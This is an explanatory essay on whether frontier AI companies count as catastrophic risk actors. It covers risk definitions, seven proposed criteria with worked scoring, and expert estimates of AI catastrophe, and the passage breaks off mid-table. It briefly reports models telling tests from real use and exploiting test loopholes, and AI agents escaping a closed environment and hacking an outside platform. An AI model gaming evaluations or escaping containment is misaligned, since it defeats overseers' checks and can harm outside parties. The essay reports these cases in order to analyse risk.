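# Should AI companies be treated as catastrophic risk actors, and on what criteria?

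## What is a catastrophic risk actor?

A catastrophic risk actor is an organisation whose activity materially raises the chance of a catastrophe, whether or not it intends one. The term could cover a state with a nuclear arsenal, an oil company or a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses. Some researchers and campaigners now apply the idea to the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models are large programs that learn from data how to write text, solve problems, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision.

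The definition leaves out intention because institutions can endanger the world without wanting to destroy it. Much of the older work on who might destroy the world looked at people who would want to, such as members of apocalyptic cults. FJehn (2026) reviews that work in *Who shapes global risk?* and argues that such people lack the resources, while the institutions that have them probably have no wish to do it. In FJehn's view, AI developers, fossil fuel producers and nuclear-armed states still endanger everyone because profit and competition push them to accept the danger.

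### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm to society. Existential risk, a narrower category, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and notes that fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it more broadly, to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth. A catastrophe can be existential even if no one dies. For example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopia, since humanity could not recover from it.

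Every existential catastrophe is a catastrophe, but a pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe without threatening the human species. Someone who thinks AI could never cause human extinction might therefore still have good grounds to call an AI company a catastrophic risk actor.

The word "risk" is ambiguous too. Kasirzadeh separates four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The definition of a catastrophic risk actor uses probability. Multiplying by the harm can change which actors look worst. For example, an actor that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths adds 100 expected deaths, twice as many as one that adds a 50% chance of 100 deaths.

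Two recent definitions of "very large" harm differ widely. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on AI developers, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over three rounds, uses a much higher threshold, such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy.

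In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues give the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. If an AI model had provided expert-level help in making the sarin, the attack would have exceeded California's threshold more than a hundred times over but fallen well short of the top level on the experts' scale. The company that made the model would therefore be a source of catastrophe under one definition and of serious but lesser harm under the other.

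California's threshold also requires a single incident, so it misses harm that builds up over years. The experts' scale puts different kinds of harm at the same level, and Saeri and colleagues concede that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An estimate of "the chance of catastrophe from AI" means little unless its author says which threshold it uses.

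### Three claims in one label

Calling a company a catastrophic risk actor can mean that it adds to the risk of catastrophe, that it is responsible for doing so, or that governments and others should therefore treat it differently. People can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

A company's causal contribution is the amount of risk that exists because of what it does. Estimating it means comparing the actual world with one in which the company acted differently. California's law includes a version of this comparison. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and information does not count if anyone could find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The comparison is harder when the company has rivals, because its defenders can make the replaceability argument, which is that others would do the same thing if the company stopped.

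Responsibility involves judgements about conduct. Saeri and colleagues divide it into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). The experts in their study assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Most governments don't train advanced models, so an actor can be responsible in this sense for reducing a risk it did little to create. Blame for past conduct, by contrast, usually depends on what the actor could have foreseen and avoided.

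An actor can also add to a risk without being responsible for it. Suppose a laboratory publishes the genetic sequence of a deadly virus to help vaccine researchers, at a time when nobody can foresee machines that build viruses from a sequence. Decades later such machines exist, and the publication makes a man-made pandemic more likely. It would be odd to blame the laboratory for this.

Different treatment might mean extra reporting duties, outside inspection or strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness. A company doesn't have to be at fault to be treated differently. California, for example, imposes duties on developers based on their computing power and revenue. Special rules are also not automatically justified when a company is to blame, because they could do more harm than good if they moved the work to less careful developers, and in some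 cases ordinary law might be enough.

### The frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among the three. SpaceX and Meta are close behind. SpaceX entered the field by absorbing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2026, its Grok 4.6 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a closely watched index, according to *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026). Scores for public models probably understate the leaders' advantage, since Axios also reported that the leading companies had more capable systems in reserve, some too sensitive for public release.

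China's list is longer. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on one large marketplace by the end of the month. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese companies are also major developers of open-weight models, which others can download and run because the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces). The research group Epoch AI estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

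Sources differ on which companies to list. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit in California, uses the name "Frontier AI Companies" for the five American firms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates safety practices, covers those five as well as Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral. The replaceability argument is stronger when there are more capable developers, but a lead of some months still lets the leading companies decide what appears first.

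### How a company makes a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and divides the work into six stages. In practice the stages overlap, and different firms sometimes handle different ones. A frontier company makes choices that affect safety at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the company decides |
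|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staff gather and clean text, images and other material, much of it from the internet | Whether to remove dangerous knowledge |
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | How large a model to train |
| Post-training | Developers refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want | Which behaviour to reward and which requests the model should refuse |
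| System integration | Engineers connect the model to tools such as web search and add filters | How much the system can do without a person's approval |
| Deployment | Staff or customers start to use the system | When to start, who gets access and whether to publish the weights |
| Monitoring | The company tracks use and fixes problems | What to watch for and when to restrict access |

In the later stages, developers alternate between training and testing. Before a release, they check for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a set of rules for running these tests and acting on the results. However, Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed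 until after release.

A company may deploy a new model internally, for instance to write its own software, long before the public sees it, and outsiders generally learn little about this use. Publishing the weights is more consequential, because the company cannot recall them and users can more easily remove the safeguards. Even if the weights stay secret, other developers can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training a cheaper model on its answers, a method called distillation.

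A company does not always decide alone how to release a model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model, and that it had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. The government stepped in at the end of the process, after the companies had chosen what to build.

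### How AI might cause a catastrophe

One route is misuse, since people could use AI to make weapons or attack computer systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a medicine-design model for toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. Turning a candidate molecule into a working weapon takes much more work, but several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks.

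Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer cannot easily stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for the more severe case in which a system is outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for that. Smaller failures have occurred since. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint describes hundreds of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) escaping a closed environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacking an outside platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later.

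AI might also concentrate power by giving a government, a company or a small group the means to watch, censor and outmanoeuvre everyone else until nobody can remove it from power. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed this among the five most severe AI risks. It might happen gradually, through what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative path, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse. Responsibility would then be much harder to trace to one company.

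Hendrycks and colleagues list two further sources of danger, competitive races and accidents inside organisations. Both can make the other outcomes more likely. A company in a hurry may release a model before testing it properly, and a company with poor security may have its model stolen.

### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that fear of an AI catastrophe was higher than ever by November 2026, after evidence that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic went public that month in a record offering. Days earlier, advocacy groups had sued five American AI companies, claiming that they were knowingly building technology that puts humanity at risk (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

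## Which criteria have been used to judge such actors?

Scholars first judged such actors by what they wanted. In 2018 Émile Torres, who studies existential risk, proposed asking who would press a button that would instantly kill every human being. Torres calls anyone who would press it an apocalyptic agent. According to FJehn, Torres's candidates included a militia leader who thought a race war would bring Christ back sooner and an environmental group that hoped a pandemic would rid the Earth of people.

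Very few people would press a button that destroyed the world. In *Agential Risks* (2016), an earlier version of the argument, Torres noted that anyone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death, which rules out most states and political terrorists. Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have won Northern Ireland by destroying the world. This criterion would also rule out every AI company, since a company needs living customers.

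Torres studied motives because a weapon is dangerous only if somebody uses it. A world with one doomsday weapon and a population of psychopaths could be more dangerous than a world full of such weapons whose people are all peaceful. Torres also recognised that peaceful people could cause a catastrophe by mistake. Suppose 500 people have access to a doomsday button, and each independently has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance of catastrophe in a decade would be over 99%, compared with about 5% if only five people had access. In Torres's view, good intentions would not help much, because moral character has no connection with avoiding accidents.

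Motives are also hard to establish. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, is the standard example of a group that wanted to end the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) write in *Existential Terrorism* that its leader came to believe the cult had to start the apocalypse. But FJehn cites interviews by the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer in which members said they expected outsiders to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and take power in Japan. If the aims of such a cult are still disputed, a test of motive is unlikely to give clear answers about a company.

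### From motive to means

Kallenborn and Ackerman asked whether terrorists could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Several groups had wanted to, but their ambitions far exceeded their abilities, and they rated the likelihood as "extremely low" in the near to medium term. One reason is that the work would take several people. Some of the world's eight billion people surely want everyone dead, but a group would need a shared ideology that supports that goal, and few ideologies do.

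They describe three ways in which terrorists might still cause such a disaster. One is an existential attack, such as releasing an engineered virus or faking a missile warning so that a nuclear state fires its own weapons. This would take extraordinary skill. Another is sabotaging a safety measure, which would take much less skill but would only matter when that measure was needed. For example, a sympathiser inside NASA could doom humanity by delaying a mission to deflect an asteroid that was already on its way.

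The remaining route, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call systemic harm, doesn't require anyone to want a global disaster. A government might respond to an ordinary terrorist attack by sending a superintelligent AI after the attackers and hastily removing its safeguards. Neither the terrorists nor the government would want the AI to threaten humanity. Their study of terrorism therefore includes actors who don't intend the catastrophe.

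Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a mathematical model of attackers' means to estimate whether a deliberate biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a great deal. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, such as developing an idea, testing it, avoiding capture and producing enough of the agent. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

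If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a lone actor has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step and an institution has a 70% chance. Over five steps, the lone actor succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the institution about once in six. Suppose also that 1,000 lone actors and one institution each make one attempt.

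| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 1,000 lone actors | Expected successes, one institution | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.17 | Institution, about 17 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | Institution, about 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.34 | Lone actors, about 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.49 | Lone actors, about 20 to 1 |

The institution is seven times as likely to pass each step. This advantage compounds, but it outweighs the thousandfold difference in numbers only after four steps. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in the full model. If an attack occurs, a powerful actor is the expected source, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

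They also found that help with the hardest step raises the overall chance of success most. A lone actor with a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 0.1% chance of completing the fifth would have an overall chance of about 1 in 1,500. Help that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to only 1 in 1,000, while help that raised the chance of completing the fifth to 10% would raise it to about 1 in 15.

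The chain starts with an actor who already wants to cause harm, which limits its use for judging companies. In the table, one institution attempts harm for every 1,000 individuals who do. If the ratio were one to 100,000, lone actors would be the more likely source even with five steps. The model therefore supports the claim that institutions are more capable, but we can't conclude that they are more dangerous overall without knowing how often they form the intention, or how often they cause the same harm by accident.

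Technology may also be shortening the chain. The post *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* places most of the risk with poorly resourced actors. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that AI could change this dramatically. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that it is hard to identify the barriers to a biological attack and harder still to know whether AI is lowering them. Nelson still worries about larger actors. In an article quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that a preoccupation with lone terrorists leaves states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined".

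An AI company could appear in this model both as a well-resourced institution that might cause harm itself and as a supplier whose product might help thousands of weaker actors get past their hardest step.

### Kemp's "agents of doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), focuses on institutions and largely sets aside whether anyone wants a catastrophe. In "Agents of Doom", a 2021 article for BBC Future, Kemp traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, which a CSER summary quotes as "secretive, unchecked, power". Individuals cannot build nuclear arsenals on their own. FJehn notes that the United States and Russia have almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, and that just 28 companies produce and maintain the American ones. In many of these institutions, FJehn writes, the profits are private but the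 public bears the possible losses.

Kemp offers a historical explanation in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp compiled the lifespans of some 300 states over 5,000 years and found that in all of them a person or group ruled through its ability to inflict violence. Kemp calls such societies Goliaths. They arose where rulers could seize stored goods such as grain and monopolise weapons, and where people found it hard to leave. In Kemp's account, these hierarchies tend to promote narcissistic and ruthless people, and the rise of one Goliath pushes its neighbours into an arms race.

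Kemp extends the argument to the present in an interview reported in *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr, 2025). He identifies today's "agents of doom" as the arms industry, big technology companies and fossil fuel producers, which compete for profit and power and cover up the risks. He would have citizens' juries oversee them, arguing that no jury would have let an oil company hide its own findings about the damage its products would do.

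The historical data give only modest support to the claim about companies. They cover states, which can tax and conscript people, and companies must answer to courts and customers in ways that ancient kings did not. The arms race argument applies better to companies, because it requires only rivals who fear coming second. An institution could well promote ruthless leaders, but one would have to show this for each company rather than infer it from the history of empires.

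More fundamentally, concentration does not establish responsibility. A firm that dismantles old warheads may have hundreds of them in its buildings while making the world safer. Concentration also depends on where one counts. FJehn attributes the bulk of carbon dioxide emissions to around 100 producers, and over half of all cumulative emissions to the United States, the European Union and China. Many of the same emissions appear in both figures, counted once where companies extract the fuel and again where people burn it, so the figures don't measure how much blame falls on the producers.

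The few companies that work on nuclear weapons don't decide whether to use them. The US president has sole authority to order a strike and doesn't need the consent of the four key advisers. The concentration of the work does show that oversight would be feasible, because 28 companies are much easier to inspect than thousands.

Kemp's argument about secrecy is stronger. The notes to an interview with Kemp in The Great Simplification's *Existential Risks* cite evidence that fossil fuel companies knew of climate predictions in the 1980s and that chemical companies knew in the 1970s that PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, were toxic. A company that conceals a danger denies other people the chance to protect themselves, and it is responsible for that however many competitors it has.

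The category may also include too much. FJehn suggests that the US military could easily count as the largest contributor to global risk, because of its emissions, its nuclear arsenal and its work on autonomous weapons. This counts what the military does to raise the risk but not what it may do to lower it. Defenders of nuclear deterrence would say that the arsenal prevents wars. They may be wrong, but to leave out reductions in risk is to assume so without argument. "Big tech" is also too broad, since it includes firms that sell phones or advertising and train no frontier models.

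If failing to act also counts, the criteria exclude hardly anyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) group vulnerabilities, the conditions that make a disaster worse, by their origin. Some come from human nature or our place in the universe. Others are passive (someone failed to act), active (someone acted badly) or intentional. A government that neglects pandemic planning creates a passive vulnerability, so counting passive vulnerabilities would make most governments agents of doom.

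Kemp's category is still a reasonable guide to where researchers should look, but it is too loose for deciding which companies a law should cover. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, accepts that the category fills a gap in the older framework. Torres asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, and recommends studying Kemp's institutions alongside people who want to do harm.

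FJehn cites a 2020 report by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who argue that malevolent people in command of powerful institutions, such as Hitler and Stalin, did many of the worst things humans have done. Motive matters in such cases, though it need not be a wish to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that if permanent global tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, the possible culprits also include anyone who might try to rule the world, such as "an erratic tech billionaire."

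### Seven criteria

The list below combines criteria from different authors, none of whom uses all seven. The evidence in the last column is a proposal for how to apply them.

| Criterion | Where it comes from | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to cause catastrophe | Kallenborn and Ackerman; Sandberg and Nelson | A plausible path, step by step, from the actor's resources to harm above a stated threshold |
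| Causal contribution | The "materially contribute" test in California's SB 53 | An estimate that the risk would be clearly lower if the actor stopped, after allowing for what others would do |
| Knowledge | Kemp's examples of concealed harm, in The Great Simplification | Dated internal documents, staff warnings, or published research that the actor could not reasonably have missed |
| Control over the risk | The Delphi study's question of who is able to address a risk | Legal authority and technical means to reduce the danger by the actor's own decision |
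| Conduct | Liu and colleagues, on passive, active and intentional causes | A record of what the actor did, or failed to do, once it knew |
| Private gain with public loss | Kemp's argument, as FJehn presents it | Income from the activity, compared with the insurance, reserves and legal liability available to pay for the harm |
| Lack of accountability | Kemp's "unchecked" power, in CSER's summary | The absence of any outside body that can inspect the actor, stop it and penalise it |

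Capacity and causal contribution help to show whether an actor adds to the risk. Knowledge, control and conduct mostly concern responsibility, and conduct also covers recklessness and consent. An actor that keeps the profits, passes on the losses and answers to nobody has a standing incentive to take too much risk, which is a reason to treat it differently even if it has behaved well so far.

An actor's capacity to cause a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a global catastrophe as an event that involves at least one of the following: a sudden disaster that governments and businesses together cannot control, significant harm on a global scale, or the failure of critical global systems. This description includes no numerical threshold, so the examples below use the figure of more than one million deaths from the expert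 survey by Saeri and colleagues.

An actor can contribute to a catastrophe that it could never cause alone. A company that makes DNA to order without checking its customers might have no means of starting a pandemic, but it might remove the hardest step for someone who wants to start one. An actor can also have the capacity to cause a catastrophe while adding little to the overall risk. If six firms could each build the same dangerous machine, closing one of them might change very little.

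Knowledge should include what an actor ought to have known. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by not running tests. Control should be judged at a specific time, because an actor can lose it. A laboratory can decide whether to publish a dangerous method, but once the paper is out, it cannot take the method back from readers.

Two of the criteria overlap, because a legal cap on what a company must pay for an accident both leaves the public with more of the loss and makes the company less accountable. Adding up the criteria would count the cap twice. Secrecy also makes accountability harder to judge, because an organisation may hide its work from the public while government inspectors watch it closely.

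### Two test cases

An invented company, similar to the 28 companies FJehn mentions, builds and maintains nuclear warheads for the US government. It follows its safety rules, and if it withdrew, the government could give the work to another firm. By comparison, to study how pandemics start, an invented public laboratory makes a flu virus spread more easily. The laboratory is careful and earns no profit, and no one else plans to do the same experiment.

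*Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, distinguishes three ways a laboratory could do harm: accidental release, deliberate misuse of biological material, and publication of information that helps others cause harm. An escaped virus could cause a much larger disaster than the laboratory's size would suggest. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that biological agents copy themselves, so their spread has no obvious upper limit, but natural barriers and medical responses make extinction much harder to cause than mass death.

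Outside checks on such laboratories are patchy. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of security risks in biology, cites an expert who said that no official international database of the highest-security laboratories exists and that governments don't have to acknowledge having them. A consulting company added that incidents go unreported. The invented laboratory does answer to a national funder, so it only partly meets the accountability criterion.

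In the scores below, 1 means that the actor meets the criterion, 0.5 that it partly does, and 0 that it does not.

| Criterion | Weapons contractor | Pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.5: its products could kill millions, but it cannot launch them | 1: an escaped virus could kill millions |
| Causal contribution | 0: another firm would take over the work | 1: the virus would not otherwise exist |
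| Knowledge | 1: it knows what warheads do | 1: it knows why the experiment is dangerous |
| Control | 0: the president decides on their use | 1: it can cancel the experiment |
| Conduct | 0: it follows the rules | 0: it follows the rules |
| Private gain with public loss | 1: it profits, and a war would harm everyone | 0: it makes no profit |
| Lack of accountability | 0.5: secret from the public, but the government inspects it | 0.5: national oversight, but no international oversight |
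| **Total out of 7** | **3** | **4.5** |

If meeting any one of the seven criteria is enough, both are catastrophic risk actors, but so is almost everyone who works near a serious danger. A climate scientist, for example, meets the knowledge criterion. If an actor must meet all seven, neither qualifies, and a laboratory could run an extremely dangerous experiment yet avoid the label by cooperating with inspectors and forgoing a profit.

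A weighted rule avoids both extremes, but its result depends on the weights. If an actor needs at least half of the available points to qualify, then with equal weights the laboratory qualifies with 64% and the contractor falls short with 43%.

Someone who cares mainly about the size of the risk might give 25 points each to capacity and causal contribution, 20 to control, 10 each to knowledge and conduct, and 5 each to private gain and lack of accountability. The laboratory then scores 82.5 out of 100 and the contractor 30. Someone whose view is closer to Kemp's might give 25 points each to private gain and lack of accountability, 15 each to knowledge and conduct, 10 to capacity, and 5 each to causal contribution and control. With these weights, the contractor scores 57.5 and the laboratory 47.5, so only the contractor qualifies.

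This last result is hard to accept because a catastrophic risk actor must, by definition, add to the risk, and the contractor qualifies as one despite scoring zero for causal contribution. Profit and secrecy can make an organisation worse, but they can't substitute for a causal contribution. It seems better to require that contribution first, then use the other criteria to decide how responsible the actor is and what should happen to it.

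Under such a rule, whether an actor qualifies depends heavily on what others can do or are about to do. If the contractor owned the only plant that could make an essential part, it could qualify, because its withdrawal might shrink the arsenal. If ten other laboratories were about to create the same virus, the careful laboratory might not qualify, even though its work would be just as dangerous.

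## How large is the risk from AI, and how much of it comes from the companies?

No AI disaster has killed a million people, so researchers estimate the likelihood of one by asking people who study the subject. The most detailed recent estimates come from Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

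### What the experts estimated

Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance to take part. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

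The experts did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest severity ratings.

| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations |
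|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems able to cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals of their own | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to build weapons or attack computer systems | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups using AI to gather power and wealth | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing, and releasing unsafe systems as a result | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
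| False information | AI systems spreading false or misleading claims | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Mitigations lowered every figure, but none fell below 5%, and environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%. The figure for competitive dynamics more than halved, which may mean experts consider racing one of the easier problems to fix. Saeri and colleagues are cautious about such comparisons because a risk that starts higher has further to fall, and because they described the mitigations so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies.

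The experts also scored each type of actor from 1 to 5 on its responsibility for addressing each risk, using a single score to cover capability, obligation and causal influence. Developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern them typically scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Members of the public scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, and the experts rated users of AI just as vulnerable. They rated suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data the least vulnerable, with a typical score of 2, and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

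This fits the criterion of private gain with public loss, since the people who make the decisions are mostly not the people who would suffer. The scores support the claim that developers ought to reduce the danger, but because they combine duty, ability and influence, they don't measure how much of the danger developers cause.

### Why the percentages are beliefs

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model.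 Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. An average can hide that disagreement. If a fifth of a panel put the chance at 80% and everyone else put it at 5%, the average would be 20%, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave.

The format of the question may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study.

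The choice of panel may also have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with accurate track records do. In the forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite, estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, so the gap between the two sets of estimates is smaller than it looks, but nobody knows by how much.

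The 21.5% also includes the chance of a $100 billion loss, so it is not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during testing, after finding that some of the risks already caused more than that in damage every year.

Adding the 24 risks together would not give the overall risk, which depends on how they are related. With 18 risks that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85% if the risks are independent, but only 10% if a single event would set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues consider the risks likely to be correlated and did not estimate a combined figure.

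These are reasons to discount the numbers heavily, though not to zero. If the panel overstated the five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities twentyfold, the chance would still be about 1%. Estimates of the chance of human extinction also vary widely. Forecasters in one large tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI advances at around 10%.

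### The view of AI as a normal technology

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the danger in AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it is potentially transformative but remains a tool that people can keep under control. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to change before they can make good use of it. After Edison's first central power station opened, factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

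In this view, the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment and only secondarily from development. This contradicts the premise behind calling a company a catastrophic risk actor, which is that its activities cause much of the risk, at least for a company that mainly trains ever more capable models. Training a model would add little risk until somebody used it, and there would be time to regulate that use sector by sector.

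The argument about misuse is the most concrete. An attacker might ask a model to write a persuasive email, and the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block too much honest work or miss the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, software security and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

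In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They also argue that an organisation would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and that a system with dangerous habits would fail those tests.

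The latest form of the view gives more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor and his coauthors favour many kinds of defence, centred on society's ability to withstand shocks. Alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is only one part of their approach.

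Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics are wrong to expect superintelligence to overcome every human obstacle. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, slowing a few companies down would improve safety less than the critics hope.

AI development and deployment overlap, which makes their risks hard to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and hacked an outside platform. The harm began inside the company, since no customer had put the agents to work on anything important. Companies also use unreleased models to build the next ones. But the July incident was far from a catastrophe, and ordinary security work could contain it, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

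Even if the normal technology view is right, the frontier companies still bear some responsibility for the risk. They deploy their models as well as train them, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives deployers and developers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. On this view, much of the companies' contribution to the risk comes from what they sell rather than what they build, and others contribute too, such as a hospital or bank that connects a model to an important system.

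### Dividing the contribution

A catastrophe usually requires several actors to do something. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces the steps from hazard to event to consequence for six kinds of disaster. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of the biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A developer creates the hazard, but an attacker has to release the agent. Chin notes that the same abilities serve medical research, so creating the hazard is not in itself misconduct.

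| Actor | What it adds to the risk | What limits its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They decide how capable a model is and what safeguards it has | Rivals may build similar models |
| Chip makers | They supply the specialised chips that frontier training requires | They do not design the models |
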